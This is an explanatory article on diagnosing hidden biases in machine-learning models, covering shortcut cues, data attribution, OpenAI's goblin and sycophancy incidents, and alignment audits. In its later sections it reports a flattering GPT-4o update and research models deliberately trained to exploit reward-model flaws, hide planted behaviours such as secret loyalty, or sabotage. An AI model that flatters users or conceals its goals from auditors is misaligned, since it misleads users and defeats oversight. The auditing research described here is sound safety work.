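The team can also delete everything from the data except the suspected cue. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, using the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a drawing. A speech model they trained on the recordings was 97.2% accurate, but the same kind of model reached only 78% to 81% on three similar datasets.

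The researchers used the timestamps in the transcripts to extract the silences. They joined the silences of each recording end to end so the model could not use the length of individual pauses, which might be a real symptom. A model trained on these silences was 98.9% accurate. Accuracy was only 57% to 61% on the silences of the other datasets. Two of those datasets were cleaned-up recordings from the Pitt corpus, which suggests that the cue was background noise and not something about the patients.

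This test shows that a model can predict the diagnosis from the noise alone, but not that a model trained on speech would do so. To check this, the researchers trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelling each interviewer's recording with the participant's diagnosis. Accuracy was 83.1% on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on a Mandarin dataset. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, which could explain some of the accuracy on both datasets. The higher accuracy on the Pitt corpus is hard to explain unless the model had also learned to use the recording conditions.

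### Tracing a mistake to training examples

A team can use data attribution to estimate which training examples led to the model's output on a particular case. The exact method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure how the loss on that case changes. Doing this for every example would require one training run per example.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $\ell(z)$ be the model's loss on example $z$, and let $n$ be the number of training examples. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how the gradient itself changes. If training has reached a minimum, removing $z$ shifts the weights by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$. The loss on another case $z'$ then changes by about

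$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ would make the model worse on $z'$, so $z$ had helped.

Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts that number for every case. Its loss is half the squared error, and its 100 training values average 4, so it predicts 4 and $H$ is 1. The gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 for a training value of 10, and 4 − 3 = 1 for a new case with a true value of 3. According to the formula, removing the 10 would change the loss on the new case by −0.06. Actually removing it lowers the average to 3.94 and changes the loss by −0.059.

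The formula is much harder to apply to large networks. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries and would take about 60 petabytes to store. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also points out that developers rarely train networks to a minimum, so the formula's assumptions usually don't hold.

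TrackStar, a method from 2025, makes the calculation affordable. It compresses each gradient with a matrix $P$ and replaces the Hessian with a smaller matrix $R$, which records how the compressed gradients vary together. It then compares directions:

$$u(z) = R^{-1/2}P\,\nabla\ell(z), \qquad \text{score}(z,z') = \frac{u(z')\cdot u(z)}{\lVert u(z')\rVert\,\lVert u(z)\rVert}$$

Dividing by the lengths stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating every list, but the score then only ranks examples and no longer predicts how much the loss would change. Estimating $R$ takes one pass through the training gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues still scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences, because scoring their full training text would have taken too much compute.

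### How reliable is data attribution?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested TrackStar and two other attribution methods on small language models. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, since it must have learned these from the removed sentences. A good attribution method should rank those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property. The results also depended on the property, the size of the model and the method.

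Other results are mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research on much larger models, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 top-ranked documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a simple formula for matching words, outperforms gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and does worse on others.

Checking the scores against retraining takes many training runs, because two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over 50 random seeds to reduce this noise. Testing the removal of 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 short texts took 2,550 training runs.

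A more basic difficulty with hidden bias is that a shortcut usually comes from thousands of examples, so removing one barely changes the model. The team should therefore look for a feature that is more common among the top-ranked examples than in the training data as a whole. Adebayo and colleagues found that influence functions brought up more training pictures with the planted cue when the test picture contained it, but someone had to choose a test picture with the cue.

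A matched pair of test cases makes the search more specific. Sindlinger and colleagues use two sentences that are identical except that only one has the property being studied. They measure a training example's influence on each, then subtract its influence on the sentence without the property from its influence on the sentence with it. A factory could do the same with two photographs of one part on different backgrounds. Influences that come from the part itself should then mostly cancel out.

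### Retraining without the cue

An edited picture can show that a finished model responds to a cue, but not how it learned to. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, but did not test this. To test this explanation, a team can change the training data, retrain the model and see whether the failure disappears. This is the strongest test because it directly changes the suspected cause.

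The Alzheimer's researchers removed steady background noise from the recordings, evened out the volume and trained again. Accuracy on the silences fell from 98.9% to 63.1%, and accuracy on the full recordings fell from 97.2% to 82.0%, close to the figure for the other datasets. On the Mandarin recordings, the same cleaning changed accuracy only from 81.0% to 80.7%, which suggests that the larger drops did not come from damage to the speech. Cleaning did not change the length of the silences, so their length cannot explain much of the original result.

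When a team can't remove a cue, it can balance it instead, so that the cue is equally common in every class. Zech and colleagues balanced the pneumonia rates of their two hospitals while keeping the number of patients the same. Keeping the number the same is important because a model can also fail for lack of data. Suppose each of two classes has 392 pictures that fit the shortcut and 8 that break it. The simplest way to balance them is to keep 8 of each kind in each class, which leaves only 32 of the 800 pictures. A fair test compares a model trained on those 32 with one trained on 32 pictures in the original proportions.

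The team also needs to train each version with several random seeds, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their seed can behave differently on new data. If the failure remains, the suspected cue was not the only cause, though the new model may have picked up another shortcut. If the failure disappears, something the team changed was responsible. The team should change as little as possible, because a change can remove more than the suspected cue. Noise removal, for instance, can also take out quiet breathing sounds.

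Retraining usually takes more computing time than the other tests because it requires a full training run for every version and seed. The team also has to find the cue in the training data or collect new cases without it. For a model that took months to train, even one extra run may be impractical.

### Testing the dark table

Suppose the manufacturer suspects that its model misses defects at the new plant because it learned to use the background. A quick first check is to look at heatmaps for the missed defects. If they highlight the conveyor and ignore the scratches, the suspicion is more likely to be right. Highlighted scratches make it less likely but don't rule it out, because the background can also change how the part looks. Many cameras set their exposure automatically, so a dark table would make them brighten the whole picture, including the part. The model could then be using the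 part's brightness, and the heatmap would highlight the part.

The team can next photograph 100 defective and 100 good parts on both surfaces, with the same camera and lamp. The background model would change its answer for all 200. The earlier model that combined both cues would give a scratched part a 99% chance of a defect on the dark table and 23% on the light conveyor. If hardly any scores change, the suspicion is wrong, at least for parts like these. The team can also replace the background digitally, which leaves the exposure unchanged. If moving the part changes the answer but replacing the background does not, the cue is probably the exposure.

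To use data attribution, the team takes a missed defect from the new plant and ranks the training pictures by how much each one helped the model towards the correct answer. If the model relies on the background, the most helpful pictures should be the exceptions (defective parts on the light conveyor and good parts on the dark table), because they weaken the link between background and label. Exceptions make up 5% of the training data. If they also make up about 5% of the top-ranked pictures, that is evidence against reliance on the background, but weak evidence, because these rankings can be unreliable.

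Finally, suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 training pictures of each class, including 500 exceptions to the usual background in each. It can train one set of models on a balanced selection of 2,000 pictures, 500 for each combination of class and background, and another set on 2,000 pictures in the original proportions. Both sets of models classify the same labelled parts from the new plant. If the balanced models find many more of the defects at a similar rate of false alarms, the background pattern in the training data caused at least part of the failure. If both sets miss equally many defects, and the balanced models can recognise scratches on other test pictures, the team should drop the dark table as an explanation and look at the lamp, the camera or the supplier.

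## How are such failures traced in large language models?

A factory's inspection model answers the same question about every photograph, so one test set can cover its whole job. People ask a large language model for recipes, legal advice, jokes and computer code, and many of these requests have no single correct answer. Developers therefore run many separate evaluations, each covering a small part of what people ask for. If none of them measures a particular behavior, the model can pass them all and still show that behavior in millions of conversations.

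A bias can also enter at more points. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Developers start with a base model pre-trained on a very large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. So the hidden bias may be in text that an earlier model wrote, or in a reward signal that gives high scores to something the developers did not mean to encourage.

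### The goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

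A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures even more often, and a second analysis found a slice where they were concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of these, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

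$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

A general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly, but the concentration alone does not show that training was responsible. Instructions to be playful may bring out playful words in any model, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask about fantasy games more often. OpenAI suspected training because mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next.

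The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses that models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Since each comparison was within the same task, the difference can't be explained by the words appearing more often in tasks with higher scores.

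The link between goblins and higher scores is still a correlation, since responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. A team could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word, leaving the rest of the response unchanged and scoring it again. The reward could have increased the number of goblins by favouring either the word itself or a style in which goblins are common. If it favoured the style, other creatures could appear once the goblins were removed. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

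### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per thousand responses with the instructions, they might rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without them. This pattern is consistent with a habit learned under the instructions carrying over to responses without them. A second cause acting on both conditions would produce the same pattern, although the comparison of reward signals had found only one obvious candidate.

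Reused text can also spread a verbal tic. When developers fine-tune a model on responses from earlier models, a tic that one round of training has made more common appears in the examples for the next. If each round raised the frequency of a word by half, three rounds would make it about 3.4 times as common. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Reused text could therefore have contributed to the increase, but the search doesn't show how much.

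OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in one version of GPT-5.4 dropped. This intervention removed the personality's instructions but left the trained model unchanged. The drop shows that many goblins appeared only when the instructions were present, as the earlier count had suggested, but it does not show why the model responded to the instructions that way.

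OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it can't be used to test whether removing the reward works. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

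OpenAI gives no results from a direct test of its explanation, which would compare two copies of a model trained identically except that only one received the Nerdy reward. The explanation is convincing for the Nerdy responses, where the reward, the instructions and the goblins all appear together. It is plausible but less certain for the wider spread, because transfer within reinforcement learning and the reuse of old responses would leave similar traces.

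### An update that flattered its users

The goblins were mostly harmless, but a similar problem a year earlier affected how ChatGPT responded to people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made its answers much more sycophantic, meaning that they were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good sense. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

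The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly" off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases did not measure sycophancy, although it was researching related problems. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

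OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose training uses a weighted sum of two reward signals. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from user feedback, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9.

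| Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed between the two rows, but training now encourages flattery. The switch occurs when the weight on the main signal falls below two thirds, so a team that examined each signal separately would find no change.

The user trial was a poor check on this kind of bias because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on their feedback will flatter them and score better in the trial for doing so. Although it involved real users, the trial had the same weakness as a held-out test set in which every defective part lies on a dark table. The expert testers were useful because they didn't judge the model by that feedback.

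OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the release. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old version removed every change, so OpenAI could not tell from this which one was responsible. Besides the change involving user feedback, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. A team would need to train eight versions to compare every combination of three changes. Removing one change at a time from the full update would take only three extra versions and would often be enough, but it can miss the cause if any two of the changes can produce the problem. OpenAI named a likely cause but did not report such a comparison, so the evidence that user feedback was responsible is weaker than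 the evidence against the Nerdy reward.

### From internal activity to a fault in the data

In both of those cases, people could describe the odd behaviour and then search for what encouraged it. Sometimes, though, the behaviour gives little idea of what to search for. For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they traced this to the fine-tuning data.

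A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers trained a second model to read an activation $h$ and write a short description $z$ of it, and a third to turn the description back into an activation $\hat{h}(z)$. They trained both to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

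The third model receives only the description, so a description with little information about the activation leads to a large error. In the finished systems, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation between activations. A low error does not guarantee that a description is readable or true. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the model that writes them on summaries of ordinary text and limited how much further training could change it.

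One English prompt had received a Russian reply, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before any obvious clue appeared in the prompt. The word "vodka" came later, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

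This suggested that somebody might have translated the prompts of some fine-tuning examples into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to detect faint signs that an English prompt came from a speaker of another language, and then reply in that language. These signs would serve as a shortcut, as the dark table did. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

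Finding examples one has predicted is better evidence than finding something odd after a long search, since a large training set will contain many oddities. Measuring how much those examples contributed would still require training without them. Data attribution could have started from the Russian reply and traced it back to the training data. The researchers instead used the descriptions to form an idea of what to look for, which they could then check by reading the data.

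### An audit with a known answer

Investigators of a real failure can't be sure they have found the whole cause, so researchers also plant a fault in a model and see whether investigators who don't know about it can find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model in 2025 for a blind auditing experiment, and later researchers have used it to test AI agents as investigators.

The planted fault concerned reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the pre-training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including one for chocolate in recipes and one against advising people to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who notices chocolate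 in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To succeed, the investigator must discover that the model's odd habits exploit what it has learned about the flaws of reward models.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reported that agents needed both tools for reading the model's internal activity and a way to search its training data to solve this puzzle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents could identify the root cause without the training data if they were given written descriptions of the model's internal activity. A typical successful agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The descriptions helped much less with listing the model's individual habits.

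The models that produced these descriptions started as copies of the model under investigation, so they had in effect already learned the invented study, even though their training to write descriptions did not include it. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from about two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so a team that read only that layer would have missed the cause of those habits.

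Surprisingly, agents that could search only the pre-training text did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents with access to everything mostly searched the data from later training stages, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to come from there. Agents with only the pre-training text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. A team that had just traced one problem to a reward signal could easily make the same mistake and search mostly the later data for the cause of the next problem.

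### Fifty-six planted faults

A single model provides only a narrow test, whereas *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, made by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit to them. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models were trained on example conversations showing the behaviour, and the other half on documents describing it.

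An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. This scoring is generous, because a developer would still have to find out which guess to believe.

| Help given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
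| A helper model that gets the model to write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best results depended on the helper model. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone. Trying many different prompts helped more than any tool for reading or altering a model's internal activity.

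Those tools did help on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against admitting it. They made little difference on models trained with example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence when tested alone but still not help the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, could not tell the evidence from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion.

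The method of planting affected the results more than most of the tools did. With the best tool, the agent found more than 80% of the behaviours planted with documents. The tool helped much less with behaviours planted with conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared when the researchers had also used the stronger training against admitting them. Accidental habits such as the goblins come from examples and rewards, so the high success rates on documents are probably a poor guide to how often the agent would find such habits. But nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its goblins, so the hardest models in the collection may be harder to diagnose than most accidental cases.

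Audits can work well when a model does not hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release checks on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and open sabotage is much easier to notice than a slightly flattering tone.

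A developer also has copies of the model from before and after each stage of training, which most outside auditors lack. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. Such a comparison can also narrow the search for a cause, since a behaviour that first appears after a training stage must be at least partly due to that stage.

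### How far to trust a reading of internal activity

Written descriptions of activations often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for a text about Korean history, a description might name a particular source on the subject that the text never mentioned. General themes were more often right than specific claims, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. A harder problem is that the describing model might infer something from an activation that the original model never used.

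One way to test a description of a model's activation is to edit it. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time. The description had captured something that affected the output, though not completely.

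The method is also too slow to apply to every token of a long conversation. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of text, and the researchers found full coverage impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. They have to choose which parts to read, and they may miss the part that matters.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is nonetheless putting more effort into such tools. The company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on explaining neural networks completely, but now puts more of its effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators can learn less from what a model writes. Google DeepMind's team described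 a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey argues that as models' written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect their internal activity directly. For a team tracing a fault, a description of internal activity is best treated as a lead. With the Russian replies, the description became convincing only when the researchers checked the training data and found English prompts paired with foreign-language answers.

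## What does the investigation cost?

Much of the cost of a hidden bias can build up before anyone starts to investigate. A simple estimate adds six parts:

$$\text{cost} = \text{harm} + \text{labels} + \text{experts} + \text{access} + \text{computing} + \text{delay}$$

Harm is the damage the model's mistakes cause before anyone detects the failure. Labels are the correct answers that people supply for recent cases. Experts are the engineers and specialists who look for the cause. Access is the work of obtaining the original data and finding out how people collected it. Computing is the price of the training runs that test an explanation. Delay is what the experts' other projects lose in the meantime, excluding the experts' pay, which is already counted under experts.

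### A price for the dark table

Suppose the new plant makes 10,000 parts a week, 200 of them defective. Compared with the surface model, the background model misses 170 more defects a week and raises 1,470 fewer false alarms. Assume a missed defect costs $100 and a false alarm costs $2, the price of having a person check one part. The extra missed defects cost $17,000 a week and the avoided false alarms save $2,940, for a net cost of $14,060 a week.

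All the prices and durations in the table are assumptions.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Six weeks before detection | $84,360 |
| Labels | Inspectors check 5,000 parts at $2 each | $10,000 |
| Experts | Two engineers for three weeks, at $4,000 a week each | $24,000 |
| Access | One more engineer-week to find the old photographs and ask how people took them | $4,000 |
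| Computing | 20 training runs at $5 each | $100 |
| Delay | Another project, worth $5,000 a week, starts three weeks late | $15,000 |
| Total | | $137,460 |

Because only 2% of parts are defective, the inspectors have to check 5,000 to find the roughly 100 defects needed for the test that moves parts between the two surfaces. Parts returned by customers would be a cheaper source of defects for that test, but they would not show how often the model fails. The 20 training runs use ten random seeds each for the balanced data and the original proportions, and they are cheap because the model is small.

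The harm from those six weeks makes up 61% of the total, but it has already happened when the manufacturer decides whether to investigate. The other five parts come to $53,100, less than four more weeks of harm would cost. An investigation that leads to a cheap repair would therefore soon pay for itself.

The harm also continues while the engineers work, adding about $42,000 over three weeks. Switching the model off would not help much at these prices, because checking all 10,000 parts by hand would cost $20,000 a week, the same as the 200 missed defects.

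### How long failures go unnoticed

The harm depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Uber's *D3* (2023) describes one that a data scientist noticed only after 45 days. An experiment in Uber's app had changed how the app logged fares, and one component of the fare went missing from 10% of sessions in major US cities. Uber used this data to train the models behind its fares. It estimates from a simulation that an incident of this size would cost "millions of dollars" in revenue. It adds that tracing such a fault takes up several teams' working time, but doesn't estimate what that time costs.

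Uber then built D3, a system that monitors the columns of a dataset for unusual changes. Uber reports that the average time to detection is now two days, more than 20 times faster than before. That ratio is roughly 45 days divided by two, so Uber may be comparing an average with one bad case. In the dark-table example, detection after two days would cut the harm from $84,360 to about $4,000.

D3 suits a logging fault like this one, which began on a particular day. It learns what is normal from the previous 90 days of data, so it might miss a hidden bias that was there from the start.

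*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, mostly in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. One e-commerce team noticed only "after a few months" that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. The software had raised no error, because a filter that removes too much still runs normally. A member of the same group said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", meaning that the team heard about problems when somebody saw an odd output.

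Model quality is so hard to monitor that the public is often first to detect an incident, according to *ML Outage Fable* by Underwood (2021), who founded the Google group that keeps the company's machine-learning systems running. For example, users complained about the goblins in ChatGPT roughly four months before OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis model for up to three years when the Michigan study appeared.

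In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to count how often monitoring misses a failure. Of 36 public incidents, 19 raised no alert, and people found them through audits, reviews or complaints. The median time to detection was 72 hours, but it was 720 hours (30 days) for five incidents in which the evaluation itself had failed.

The 19 incidents show that silent failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Bajaj treats failures of evaluation as silent by definition, and without those five, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) raised no alert. Only Bajaj judged whether an alert had gone off; a second person labelled 20 of the incidents, but only by type of failure. The incidents come largely from court records, regulators and the press, so they are unusually severe. At least one, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, did not involve machine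 learning.

### Finding the cause by hand

Interviews give a better picture of the labels and expert time required. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from 2021 and 2022 with 18 engineers responsible for models in live use. One, at a small finance company, said that feedback on the model's predictions always came at least two weeks late. Another said that paying outside firms for labels was expensive, and described a two-to-three-year effort to set up regular hand-labelling of live data.

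A third engineer's company had freelancers label about 20 examples a day. At that pace, they would need two days to label the 40 or so cases that can confirm a failure in a known slice, and 250 days to label the manufacturer's 5,000 parts. Labeling a small number of examples each day is therefore useful for checking a suspected failure but far too slow for finding rare defects in a random sample.

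Ten of the 18 engineers described a central queue of bugs that was often too long for the team to clear promptly. Most bugs were one-offs, so solving one probably did little to speed up the next. False alarms also took up time. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Another said that new colleagues "freak out" during their first turns on call because they don't know where to look.

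Teams sometimes avoid the investigation by correcting the model's output. One model had trouble recognising the name of Egypt's president, which people spell in many ways. Retraining it would have meant relabelling all the training data, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. That was probably sensible for one name. But these rules accumulate, and one engineer considered them too risky to remove even after the model improved. They can also make the next fault harder to trace, because the team has to work out whether a wrong answer came from the model or from a rule.

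In one of the focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, a practitioner recalled "a pretty busy two weeks" of tracing a single fault. Someone had changed a setting for how data entered the system, and the effect passed through several stages before it appeared as an increase in false alarms. Five of the seven groups had no overall map of how data moved through their systems, so they traced faults by hand, one step at a time. The other two had software that produced a map automatically, and one of them could see at once which filter had shrunk its sample.

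Such a map starts where the data enters the software, so it would not show the manufacturer that the defective parts were photographed on a dark table. To learn that, the team would need a record of how the photographs were taken, or somebody who remembers.

The people who remember how a model was built may have left. Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had not built the models they maintained, and one said that some of the company's models were six or seven years old. Several found that when a colleague left, nobody else could easily interpret the limits that colleague had set for each input. Even good records may not be enough. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that the company tracked every version of its settings, but that no one automatically matched those versions to sudden changes in the data.

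Tracing also leaves experts less time for other work. Microsoft (2020) describes a project with Philips, whose data scientists built models for intensive care, including one that predicts deaths. Manually investigating unexpected changes in the data took "valuable time away" from the team's work on these models.

There are few figures for the cost of diagnosis alone. Uber's estimate covers lost revenue, and Leest and colleagues report how long a fault took to trace but not how many people worked on it. At the price assumed for the dark table, two weeks of work would cost $8,000 for one engineer and $40,000 for a team of five. The interviews also rely on what people remembered and chose to tell, and Leest and colleagues did not check these accounts against incident tickets or dashboards.

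Some of this work may now take less effort. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI's coding agent compared the training responses, a task the engineers interviewed in 2021 would probably have done by hand or with their own scripts. But an agent cannot shorten the wait for a correct answer that arrives two weeks late, or recover a photograph that nobody kept.

### How often is the model at fault?

A team could spend all this money on the data and then learn that the fault was in the software. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines, the chain of programs that prepares data, trains models and puts them into use. Most of the outages had more to do with the difficulty of coordinating work across many computers than with machine learning.

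Two other accounts give figures from the review. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), Stanford course notes, reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. McGlohon (2021), a Google engineer, gives 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems" in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*. The two shares for machine learning may differ because the categories are worded differently.

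These figures count outages in one pipeline at one company. A model with a hidden bias keeps producing answers on time, so a list of outages would leave out most failures caused by that bias. The review therefore cannot show what share of wrong answers comes from biased data.

The Google count supports checking the software first, and so does the difference in price. Suppose that sending the old test photographs through the live system costs $1,000, a full investigation of the data costs $53,100, and software is at fault in 62.5% of cases, as in the Google count. A team that checks the software first and stops if it finds the fault will spend about $20,900 on average, compared with about $53,700 for a team that starts with the data. Checking the software first would still cost less on average if software were at fault in only one case in fifty, so the conclusion hardly depends on whether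 Google's figures apply elsewhere.

It may be unclear who should investigate. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) calls the question of who should handle model quality problems "unsolved". Developers know what the model is supposed to do, but once a model is stable, its problems often come from the surrounding systems, which reliability engineers know better. A company that hasn't decided who is responsible may pay two teams to look for the same fault, or each team may wait for the other to act.

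In an older interview study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) focused on data. In mid-2020 they interviewed 53 practitioners: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. All worked on applications with serious consequences, such as cancer detection and landslide warnings. The researchers asked about "data cascades", their term for problems in data that compound and cause harm later. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

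In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. Other cascades forced teams into expensive rounds of rework or led them to abandon projects.

The 92% is the share of participants who had ever encountered such a problem, not the share of projects that fail. It is compatible with Google's figures because the Google review counts individual outages. The researchers found participants partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and chose fields where good data is often hard to get. The interviews also predate the wide use of large language models. They are good evidence that costly data problems were a common experience in these fields in 2020, but they do not give a current rate.

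### Who pays?

The cost is harder to bear for companies with few specialists. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* recounts an executive's story of a company that hired consultants to build a model to predict demand for groceries. The model took six months to build and worked well at first. A year later, it was ordering too much of some items, which expired, and too little of others. Staff corrected its predictions by hand until the predictions became unusable.

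The company could pay the same consultants a very high price, pay new ones even more because they would have to learn the system, or hire its own team. The story sounds more like a change in demand than a hidden bias, but the company would face the same three choices in either case because it had bought a model without the knowledge needed to diagnose it.

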